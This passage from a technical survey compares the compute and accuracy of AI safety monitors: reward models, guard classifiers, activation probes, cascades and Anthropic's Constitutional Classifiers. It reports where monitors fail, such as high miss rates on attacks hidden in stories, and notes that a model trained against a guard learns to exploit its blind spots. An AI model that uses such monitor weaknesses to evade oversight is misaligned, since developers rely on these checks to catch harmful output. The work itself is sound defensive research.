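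Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe and use it to train a new one from their own model. The code, settings and perhaps the comparisons carry over, but the trained weights may not.

This also makes a refit harder to test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the direct judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. One model trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end. These ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter judge, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive, so the ranking is uncertain. The finding still agrees with the *RewardBench 2* result that accuracy on stored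 answers is a weak guide to training results. Running that benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes. A training run is a more informative test, but it took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 GPUs.

### What one reward-model pipeline costs

Published compute tables tend to cover only part of the pipeline. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that passes its own activations through a dictionary and adds up the active features using learned weights. Their table lists 40 hours on RTX 3090 graphics cards for the dictionary and 40 hours on A100s for the reward model. An RTX 3090 has roughly a quarter of an A100's peak speed, so the dictionary accounts for about a fifth of the listed compute.

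The table has no entry for labels, because the team used an existing set of 80,000 comparisons. It also has none for scoring during reinforcement learning or for refits, because the team judged the reward model by benchmark and didn't use it to train a language model. The team also tried 13 combinations of layer, dictionary size and sparsity on the smaller of their two base models, and the table doesn't show clearly whether its hours include those runs.

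Malik and colleagues give enough detail for a fuller estimate. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours for each pass over the data, mainly on H100s, and they trained about 120 of them. They also trained five 70-billion-parameter reward models, at 1,280 GPU-hours each. Each reinforcement-learning run took 768 GPU-hours. Together, these items come to about 27,000 of the project's 55,000 GPU-hours. The rest must have gone to extra passes and work that they don't itemise.

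Scoring isn't separated from the rest of a run, but the rules of thumb allow an estimate. The protected model generates each token of an answer, and three other models process it: the reward model, a frozen copy of the original model, and a value model that predicts the score. If each model has $N$ parameters, this takes $8N$ FLOPs per token. Training the protected model and the value model takes another $12N$. Scoring with the reward model accounts for $2N$ of the $20N$ total, which is about a tenth, or 77 hours of a 768-hour run.

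| Item | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 comparisons labelled by people | – | $100,000 |
| The same comparisons labelled by a language model | – | $160 |
| One pass of reward-model training | 64 | $160 |
| Comparing 120 candidate reward models | 7,680 | $19,200 |
| Scoring during one reinforcement-learning run | about 77 | $190 |
| The rest of that run | about 690 | $1,700 |

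*Assumes $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1 per human comparison, and $1 per million tokens for a language model reading 1,600 tokens per comparison.*

If people label the data, labeling makes up most of the cost of the first build and nearly all the cost of a refit. If a language model labels the data, the largest cost is the search for a good design, which a developer following an established recipe can mostly skip. A refit then costs a few hundred dollars, plus about $1,900 if the developer tests it with a full training run.

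The same pattern holds for a larger model. The comparisons used to train Llama 2 contain about 2.3 billion tokens, counting both answers in each pair and the conversation before them. One pass over them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model takes about $9.5\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, or 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain the largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens. At the prices above, that pass costs about $1,300 and the labels $1.4 million.

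Scoring takes a larger share of the compute when the reward model is much larger than the protected model. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter protected model, scoring would take about half the compute of the run. Raychev and colleagues found that direct judges still improved the results when they were larger than the model they trained.

### Guard models and a developer's own classifiers

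An external classifier faces less optimization pressure than a reward model, because developers don't normally train the protected model to satisfy it. A classifier that reads only users' messages hardly depends on the protected model. One that reads answers has to work despite changes in their length, tone and format, which can be large even between versions of one model. In Meta's character service, the share of answers containing emoji more than tripled between the first version and the fifteenth. Such a change could easily make a reward model misjudge which answers people enjoy, but it seems less likely to keep a classifier from detecting instructions for something dangerous.

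General guard models, which developers publish for use with many language models, benefit most from this independence. Qwen3Guard needed no further training to classify the outputs of another model in its family, and OpenAI's moderation classifier has outlasted several models released after it.

Alternatively, a developer can fine-tune a classifier from its own language model, often on its own model's answers and rules it wrote itself. This should fit the developer's traffic better, at least at first. The classifier keeps working after the developer retires the original model, because it has its own copy of the weights. Its threshold may go out of date, though, since a new model's harmless answers may set off more false alarms. Developers sometimes rebuild the classifier on a newer base model to make it more accurate, but the compute for that upgrade shouldn't count towards the change of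 model.

Rechecking the threshold takes little compute. Generating 10,000 answers of 234 tokens, the average length in the Llama 2 comparisons, takes a 70-billion-parameter model about $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs. One H100 running at half its peak speed would finish in eleven minutes, though real generation is slower. At 30 seconds per answer, a person would need 83 hours to confirm that the answers are harmless. The developer may also have to repeat expert testing, which could cost much more.

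Nie and colleagues report running safety classifiers when users created characters, during live conversations, while selecting training data and before each release. They describe refitting the reward model repeatedly but do not mention refitting the classifiers. This is weak evidence that the classifiers needed refitting less often, because the paper is mainly about engagement and gives little detail on how Meta maintained them.

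A guard model loses this advantage if the developer uses its classifications as a reward. The protected model then learns to produce whatever the guard model accepts, including harmful answers that the guard model misses, so the guard model needs the same refits as any other reward model.

### Which account a refresh belongs to

Many refreshes are needed for reasons unrelated to the protected model. People find new ways to misuse language models, companies revise their rules, and services open in new countries. If the developer would have needed a refresh even if it had kept the old model, the compute for that refresh belongs in a shared account for all the models the classifier protects. Otherwise, it belongs in the new model's account.

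| What changed | Work required | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Training moved the model's answers | Fresh comparisons; reward-model refit | Protected model |
| A successor from another lineage | New reward model trained from the successor | Protected model |
| New style or format of answers | Threshold check; perhaps new examples | Protected model |
| A new form of misuse | New examples; classifier retraining and tests | Shared |
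| A revised policy or law | New labels for old examples; retraining and tests | Shared |
| New languages or groups of users | New examples and tests | Shared |

Compute added because of greater capability is harder to assign. A stronger model may give real help with a dangerous task that its predecessor couldn't manage, so the classifier has to cover a new subject. The new model creates that need, but other models need the same coverage once they reach the same level. It seems fair to count the initial compute against the first model and treat later maintenance as shared.

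Suppose a developer runs three protected models behind one classifier. It retrains the classifier four times a year for new threats and checks it once for each model, with each check using a fifth of the compute of a retraining. The true annual total is the compute of 4.6 retrainings. If the developer counts every retraining in full for each model, the total rises to 12.6. The amortization formula should spread the compute for the shared retrainings over the combined traffic of all three models.

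The distinction also matters when a developer chooses between a probe and a classifier. Both need new labelled examples when a new threat appears, so much of that work is the same for both and doesn't affect the choice. The probe also needs refitting and retesting after many model updates, while the classifier may need only a threshold check. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on text generated from written rules, and developers can reuse those rules for the next model. A prompted language model can read the revised policy directly, so developers only have to repeat the tests.

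Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of a single safety-related feature in their reward model, which raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and barely changed other scores. A developer might be able to respond to some policy changes this way without retraining the reward model, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a language model trained on the adjusted scores behaves better. If the successor needs a reward model from its own lineage, as the Tulu results suggest, the developer will also need a new dictionary, and the compute used to train it counts toward the successor's total.

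In Meta's batches, the model and its users were changing together, so the two accounts can become mixed. A developer could separate them by running last month's prompts through the new model and having people compare the answers. If the old reward model predicts those comparisons badly, the change of model is the cause, but if it does badly only on this month's prompts, it would have needed refitting anyway.

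## Comparisons in which rival methods get the same budget

A developer choosing between methods learns most from an equal-budget comparison, which gives each method the same total compute, including the compute used to build it, and ranks the methods by accuracy. Researchers can also fix the accuracy and compare how much compute each method uses. Most published comparisons match only part of the compute or none of it, and the result can depend on which part they match.

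A researcher can match running cost alone, total compute at a stated volume of traffic, or money. Suppose a developer can build a probe with $10^{19}$ FLOPs and $20,000 of expert labels, or prompt an existing model of 8 billion parameters with no preparation. The prompted model uses $1.6\times10^{10}$ FLOPs per token and costs ten cents per million tokens, the price assumed earlier. If the two are equally accurate, the cheaper method is:

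| What the developer counts | 100 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Probe | Probe | Probe |
| Total compute | Prompted model | Probe | Probe |
| Money | Prompted model | Prompted model | Probe |

At 10 billion tokens, the probe uses a sixteenth as much compute as the prompted model, but its labels cost $20,000, compared with a total of $1,000 for the prompted model.

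### Dictionaries against linear probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether dictionary features make better probes than raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task they trained several ordinary classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes on features from Google's ready-made Gemma Scope dictionaries, choosing the 16 or 128 that differed most between positive and negative examples. They then simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score, and checked whether adding dictionary probes to the options raised the test score.

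With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected dictionaries to help when the data were poor, so they also tried training sets with as few as two examples, imbalanced classes or wrong labels. None of these conditions produced a meaningful average gain. Dictionary probes also often did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the team translated the phrase into French.

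This comparison favored the dictionary probes because it left out the compute Google had already used to train the dictionaries, about $4.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs for one with 131,000 features. Both kinds of probe need activations from the protected model, and running it over 1,024 examples of the maximum length takes $1.9\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. Even if all 113 tasks shared one dictionary, each task's share of the training compute would be about 20 times the compute for its activations. Dictionary probes also take more compute to run, since 16 features need 16 dot products per token and a linear probe needs one. The dictionary probes lost even with the training compute left out, so a full count can only weaken the case for them.

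Effort spent on the baseline matters as much as compute. When both methods read only the last token of a text, dictionary probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the dictionary probes take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised that to 19.6%. Giving the ordinary probes a comparable way to combine tokens then lowered it to 8.7%. The follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly disappeared after a hard search for a strong baseline.

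Google DeepMind, which built Gemma Scope, published a similar result for a safety task in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen. A linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single dictionary feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the dictionaries' reconstructions had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the original linear probe on the new prompts, so the dictionaries were probably discarding relevant information.

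After this and other negative results, the team gave dictionary research a lower priority. They suggested that lower-quality dictionaries might still be worthwhile if they reduced the "major up front cost" of training.

The linear probe's near-perfect score depended partly on a dictionary, though. By inspecting features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other giveaways before training the final probes. A strict account would count that help toward the linear probe's compute, or require its developer to find the giveaways another way. Kantamneni and colleagues found a way that needs no dictionary. They ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which exposed a flaw in a dataset where AI-written samples were more likely to end in a full stop. The run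 takes about $5\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, roughly 1/900 of the compute for training the dictionary.

### A fair baseline for discovery

Defenders of dictionaries object that these tests use the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher can't name in advance. In a detection task, the researcher already has the concept and labelled examples of it, so a probe can learn directly from the activations, which contain more information than the dictionary's version of them. But a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline has no concept to start from. A linear probe trained to predict clicks produces only one direction, whereas a dictionary offers a long list of candidate explanations.

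Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related objection in the discussion of DeepMind's results. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise, because the experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. That seems right, so the negative results support only limited conclusions about dictionaries in general. For a developer who wants to monitor for a known threat, though, the linear probe still works better and uses less compute.

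When dictionaries are used for discovery, a fair comparison gives another discovery method the same budget. The $4.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs that train one dictionary would be enough for a 70-billion-parameter language model to process about 320 million tokens and generate its own explanations. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline in an exercise where researchers audited a model. Someone replying to Marks doubted whether dictionaries generate better hypotheses than methods "that don't require paying a large up-front cost".

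Repeated use could still justify a dictionary. If each new question means searching 10 million tokens, the 70-billion-parameter reader uses $1.4\times10^{18}$ FLOPs per question, while running Gemma 2 9B and the dictionary's encoder takes about $1.9\times10^{17}$. The dictionary then makes up for its upfront compute after about 37 questions, if its answers are as good as the reader's and labelling its features takes no compute. Those are large assumptions, but an organisation that investigates the same model every week could plausibly ask that many questions.

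Comparisons between kinds of dictionary also need equal budgets. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with ordinary per-layer ones by substituting each for part of the protected model and measuring how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. Cross-layer transcoders did better with the same number of features. On an 18-layer model, the largest one left that token unchanged for half the prompts. But the average feature in that transcoder writes to nine layers instead of one, so each feature takes about five times as much compute, estimated from the number of weights. With equal compute, a per-layer transcoder could have about five times as many features or train on about five times as much text.

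In a separate discussion of performance under the same compute budget, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that cross-layer transcoders make circuits simpler and easier to interpret by enough to justify the compute they require, although per-layer transcoders still produce useful insights. This benefit is specific to tracing circuits, so a developer who only wants to know which features are active gains little from it and would still spend compute on the larger decoder.

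### Probes against language-model monitors

Probes compare much more favorably with language models that read the same text. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompted Gemini models, including Flash itself, at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that the probes achieved comparable accuracy at less than a ten-thousandth of the inference cost. Their main measure is a weighted average of error rates in which flagging ordinary harmless traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack. On that measure, the probe they selected had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite.

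| Error | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averages are close, but the two monitors fail on different attacks. A developer who wants to match Flash on requests hidden in stories would need more compute than the probe uses.

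This is a good reason to combine them. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute handles all the traffic and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to one that uses more. One cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of cases went to Flash, according to the main text, though an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the cost reduction than for the gain in accuracy.

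None of these ratios includes the repeated training runs, the automated design search or the long-context training described earlier, which takes 22 times as much compute. Leaving out long-context training is partly fair, because the best new designs hardly needed it. A probe design from the automated search had an error of 2.53% after training only on short prompts, compared with 2.38% for an attention probe trained on long ones. The search therefore replaced long-context training that would otherwise be repeated with every refit.

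The compute used for testing is easier to overlook. The 3,175 training prompts contain at most about 32 million tokens, assuming every one reaches the 10,000-token limit for short attacks. The 1,014 harmless long prompts used for validation and testing average more than 900,000 tokens each, so running the protected model over them takes close to 30 times as much compute as running it over the training set. This estimate excludes the extra attention computation in long texts.

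### What happens when accuracy is held equal

The million-fold compute saving that McKenzie and colleagues report excludes the compute for activations and training, and it shrinks in a similar way. The probe has a good average AUROC but is weaker at strict thresholds. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

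To get the accuracy of a stronger monitor, a developer must still run that monitor on some of the traffic. A cascade that sent the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters did about as well as running that model on everything. This cuts compute by a factor of 2.5, and McKenzie and colleagues put the typical reduction at a factor of two to three. The million-fold figure applies only when the probe is accurate enough on its own.

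The comparison also lets the probe reuse the protected model's computation, while the prompted Llama-3.3-70B monitor processes each conversation again from the start because it needed a differently formatted prompt. A developer could instead put the question at the end of the existing conversation and reuse the stored computation. With a 1,000-token conversation and a 50-token question, this would cut the monitor's compute by about 95%. McKenzie and colleagues mention this option but don't know how it would affect accuracy.

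*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, applies the same idea of reuse to several kinds of monitor. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They compared separate classifiers of several sizes with linear probes and with a copy of the protected model in which they retrained only the last layer. The copy shares all the earlier computation with the protected model, so it adds about one layer's worth of compute, plus the compute for processing a short question at the end of the prompt.

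The introduction says the retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier with about 25% overhead, but the results section describes the two as similar, which is the safer reading. The performance of a linear probe that tracked a moving average over tokens fell between that of classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead. Anthropic kept the model's architecture secret, so the study uses illustrative overheads of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe. The study did not test any monitor against attackers trying to defeat it, and weaknesses in the protected model might carry over to monitors that share its computation.

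Adding the training compute hardly changes this comparison. Let $N$ be the protected model's size and $D$ the number of training tokens. Retraining the last layer takes about $2ND$ FLOPs, nearly all of it for running the frozen layers. Fine-tuning a classifier a quarter of the size takes $6(N/4)D$, or $1.5ND$. The classifier takes slightly less compute to train, but the retrained layer uses less in total after processing about $1.3D$ tokens. All the methods use the same synthetic data, so the compute needed to generate it cancels out.

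Cunningham and colleagues trained their smaller models on amounts of text proportional to the models' size, and they point out that much more training, or distillation from a larger model, could improve them. A classifier with 2% overhead uses less compute per token than the retrained layer, by 2.25% of a forward pass. Over a trillion tokens, that saving would be enough to train the small classifier on about 375 billion more tokens. The study doesn't test whether this would close the gap in accuracy, but at high volume an equal-budget comparison would have to allow the extra training.

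### Charging for verification

Developers also use auxiliary models to check answers before choosing one. Sampling many answers and having a verifier pick the best can look efficient if the horizontal axis of a graph shows only the number of answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, charge the method for its checks as well. If a model writes $S$ solutions and a verifier of the same size writes $V$ checks of each, the compute is roughly

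$$C \propto S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Eight solutions with 32 equally long checks each therefore cost as much as 264 solutions with no checks.

The rival to verification is a majority vote, which uses the whole budget to generate solutions and returns the most common final answer. Voting made better use of compute at most practical budgets, and verification needed up to eight times as much inference compute to match it. The budget covers inference but not the training of fine-tuned verifiers, and including that training would only strengthen the case for voting. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it can't be used for most conversation.

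Reward models need less compute than other verifiers because they read each answer only once. Reading a token takes about the same number of FLOPs as writing one, so writing 16 answers and picking the best with a reward model as large as the protected model takes about as much compute as writing 32 answers. If the protected model has 70 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter reward model adds only 11% to the compute used to write the answers.

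Training that smaller reward model on 100,000 comparisons of 1,600 tokens takes as much compute as scoring 480 million tokens. At 16 answers of 234 tokens per request, the reward model would score that many tokens in about 128,000 requests. If people label the comparisons at $1 each, and scoring costs ten cents per million tokens, the labels cost as much as scoring the answers to about 270 million requests. Verification studies that count only FLOPs leave out this expense, even when they include training.

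### Which savings survive

The next table recalculates the headline ratios with build compute included, at three volumes. A value of 15 means the method uses one fifteenth of its rival's compute, and a value below 1 means it uses more than its rival.

| Comparison | Headline ratio | 10 million tokens | 10 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes probe and a prompted 8-billion-parameter model | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 130,000 |
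| The same, with 100 times the build compute | 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 15 | 1,500 |
| High-stakes cascade and its fine-tuned classifier alone | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini probe and prompted Flash | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 99 |
| Gemini cascade and prompted Flash | 50 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Retrained layer and a classifier with 25% overhead | 5.9 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

*The Gemini rows assume a build equal to 10 billion tokens of the protected model's traffic, about ten times the long-prompt tests. The last row assumes 500 tokens per training prompt and leaves out testing.*

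At 10 million tokens, the savings almost disappear. A research group or small service at that volume is usually better off prompting an existing model, unless it already has labelled data. At 10 billion tokens, the methods rank mostly as the headline figures suggest, but the largest headline ratios are far too high. The high-stakes probe has to process about 7 trillion tokens before its running compute equals the compute for a single clean build, so the million-fold figure is a limit that few services will approach. Google might, because it processes 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. If one Gemini probe covered all that traffic, its ratio would exceed 9,000 within the first month.

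Small ratios change less when the build is counted. A cascade that saves a factor of 2.5 reaches almost all of that saving by 10 billion tokens, because by then the compute used to run it outweighs the compute used to build it. The same is true of the retrained layer. Refitting the high-stakes probe every two months for a year would cut its ratio at a trillion tokens from 130,000 to about 20,000, but would not change the developer's choice.

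The probes compare less favorably when costs are counted in money. Based on the earlier estimate from total project spending, the high-stakes probe breaks even only at 70 billion tokens. Dictionary probes don't beat linear probes for a known concept at any volume, since they cost more to build and run and were usually less accurate.

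## Running costs measured on serving systems

The ratios in the previous section come from test sets and FLOP formulas. A company that serves a model to customers can estimate compute use more accurately, because it knows how much compute each check uses on its own hardware and how often a lighter check passes a conversation on to a heavier one. Anthropic has documented this unusually well for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and have gone through two generations since early 2025.

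### The first generation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a system that are easy to confuse. The prototype used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard that model. People spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break it, and it resisted their attacks well, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The updated version guarded a newer Sonnet with smaller classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one checking the user's input and the other scoring the answer token by token. The well-known overhead of 23.7% and 0.38-point rise in refusals are for the updated version, which the team tested mainly with automated attacks.

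The overhead and refusal figures are both estimates. The team calculated the overhead by applying a cost per input and output token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries, not by metering a running system. They assumed efficient software that reuses earlier computation. The refusal figure is an increase of 0.38 percentage points over Claude's refusal rate without the classifiers, although Anthropic's next paper cites it as the refusal rate itself. It comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 more refusals, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points either way.

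### From two classifiers to a probe

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three redesigns, ending with the system that Anthropic announced in January 2026.

The first change replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. The new classifier was harder to evade, but a Haiku-sized model now had to read answers that a smaller model had handled before, so the safeguard used 50% more compute.

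Next they built a cascade, in which a small model read all the traffic and passed on about 10% of it. The small model used about a third as much compute as the main classifier. They also moved to newer base models and improved the serving software, so the cascade accounts for only part of the reduction in compute.

In the final system, a linear probe on the protected model's activations replaces the small model. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the verdict weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that reuse the protected model's computation had already found that probes worked well as the first stage of a cascade.

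| System | Protected model | Safeguard compute | Production refusals | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

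*Compute is a percentage of what the two-classifier system used. A serious flaw is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.*

The figures in the compute column depend almost entirely on how much traffic each classifier processes. In the cascade, the small model accounts for about 77% of the 27.8, or 21.4. The remaining 6.4 comes from running the larger classifier on 10% of traffic, so running it on all traffic would bring that figure to about 64. The final system runs a classifier of the same size on 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which is the published total. That total therefore includes no compute for the probe.

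The system's compute overhead is therefore determined by the probe's false alarms rather than by the computation needed to run the probe. If the probe sent twice as much traffic to the classifier, the overhead would double. In a test on stored data, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and classifier together could use a hundredth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything, which implies that the probe sent about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. At the 5.5% they saw in production, the pair would use about one-eighteenth of that compute.

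The refusal column doesn't improve at every step, since both the exchange classifier and the cascade refused less traffic than the final system. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, which announced the final system, reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. Even this comparison is rough, because the rates come from different Claude models at different times. For the final system, Anthropic used a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it.

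Saving compute is less useful if the more efficient system is easier to break. The final system has the lowest rate of serious flaws, but that rate is based on a single discovered flaw. If the system were only as strong as the two classifiers, testers would have found an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed half the test questions and the bounty rules partway through the series. The results are good evidence that the final system isn't much weaker than its predecessors, but only modest evidence that it is stronger.

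### Overhead relative to what

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute that the previous safeguard used, not of the compute used to serve Claude. Anthropic puts the overhead relative to serving compute at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic".

Mixing up the two baselines leads to large errors. The cascade used about a quarter of the first generation's compute, but comparing its 27.8 with the first generation's 23.7% would make it look slightly worse. The 50% increase in compute that the announcement reports for the exchange classifier applies only to the safeguard, though a reader could take it to mean that every Claude request needed 50% more compute.

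Multiplying 23.7% by 3.5% gives 0.8%, which is close to the figure of roughly 1%, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the numbers come from different systems. The 23.7% applies to two Haiku-sized classifiers guarding a Sonnet model, the baseline of 100 applies to a later version with a smaller output classifier, and the 1% applies to Opus 4. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Opus 4 as for Sonnet 4.5, the model that the final system guards. If compute is proportional to price, a safeguard that adds 1% to the compute for Opus 4 would add about 5% for Sonnet 4.5. The two rough estimates of the overhead on a Sonnet model are therefore 0.8% and 5%, and neither the paper nor the announcement gives a measured figure for Sonnet 4.5.

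### Why the probe counts as nearly free

A linear probe that reads $L$ layers of width $d$ needs about $2Ld$ FLOPs per token. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how little this is with Google's Gemma 3 models. They give the 27-billion-parameter model 46 layers of width 4,096, and compare a probe on all of them with a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 2 \times 4\times10^9 = 8\times10^9$$

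The classifier needs about 21,000 times as many FLOPs, and they conclude that the probe's marginal cost is "effectively zero".

The model dimensions are wrong. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists 62 layers of width 5,376 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The count of 46 layers matches the 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Gemma 2, according to the model list in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 FLOPs per token. The figure for the classifier is more accurate. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4-billion-parameter model 3.2 billion parameters plus 0.7 billion in its embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. That makes 7.8 billion FLOPs per token, or 6.4 billion without the embeddings.

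The correction lowers the ratio from 21,000 to about 12,000 but doesn't change the conclusion, since the probe still adds only about 0.001% to the FLOPs of the model it reads.

The error matters more for data movement. The probe reads one activation value for every two FLOPs, or about 333,000 values per token, which is 667 kilobytes at two bytes each. Reading fewer layers would reduce this, but Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks from a stored set succeeded about 1.4% of the time when the probe read every layer, and more often with any smaller selection.

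They were more economical with what the server has to remember. To stop one odd token from cutting off an answer, they trained the probe on its average score over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w^\top h_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $h_t$ joins the activations from all the layers at token $t$. A server computing this average would have to keep the last 16 scores for every conversation. The production system instead uses a moving average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, so it stores only one number per conversation.

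### What the 1% leaves out

Anthropic's figure covers running the safeguard. It does not include the cost of building or testing it.

Language models generated the training data. In the first generation, Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model without safety training write questions and answers from a list of rules, and a second prompted model removed accidental refusals. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and generated simulated attacks. Cunningham and colleagues followed the same approach but do not report how much text they generated. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of that text did not help.

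Anthropic trained the experimental probe on labels from a larger classifier, which it had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose activations the probe reads. If the full dataset has $D$ tokens and Sonnet 4 has $N$ parameters, collecting activations for a quarter of the data takes $0.5ND$ FLOPs, and labelling that quarter with a classifier of the same size takes another $0.5ND$. Fine-tuning the classifier once on the full dataset would take $6ND$, 12 times as much as collecting the activations. The original labels from the data pipeline worked about as well. Anthropic had to train the larger classifier to find this out, but a team copying the method could skip it.

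They also recommend recomputing activations during training instead of storing them, because in their experience moving the data to and from storage took far longer than running the model again. Google stored activations for Gemma Scope, but a linear probe trains so quickly that one pass of the model can supply activations to many candidate probes at once.

Human testing of the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, and bounties in these campaigns went as high as $35,000. The first-generation programme paid out $95,000 in total. Testers sent about 1.7 million queries across the four systems in the table, and a full-size Claude model had to process each one. The resources used to test the exchange classifier and the cascade count towards developing the final design, although Anthropic also got working safeguards from both.

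Some of this work has to be repeated for a new model. The experiments used a probe on Sonnet 4, while the production system uses one on Sonnet 4.5. The paper doesn't report how much compute it took to refit the probe and choose a new threshold. A poorly chosen threshold would also increase the compute needed to run the system. By Anthropic's figure for Opus 4, each extra percentage point of traffic that the probe passes on adds about 0.2% to the model's compute.

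Serving software also needs testing. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs could defeat a classifier that was working correctly. During the first-generation tests, one bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Latency, memory and throughput

Cunningham and colleagues report the safeguard's compute but not its memory use or its latency (the delay users experience). Even when the average overhead is 1%, users can wait longer for the one exchange in 18 that goes to the larger classifier. Two papers from November 2026 measure latency and memory use for probes, one on a laptop and the other on a data-centre GPU.

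Khatri's Undercurrent, the open-source library for running probes on live traffic, offers two modes. An inline probe runs between tokens and can stop the answer immediately, but the model has to wait for it. The added delay per token is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \sum_e m_e\,(t_c + t_{p,e})$$

where $m_e$ is the number of activations that probe $e$ reads at each token, $t_c$ is the time needed to copy an activation to the main processor, and $t_{p,e}$ is the time the probe takes. An asynchronous probe reads from a queue while the model continues, so it adds no delay unless the queue fills up.

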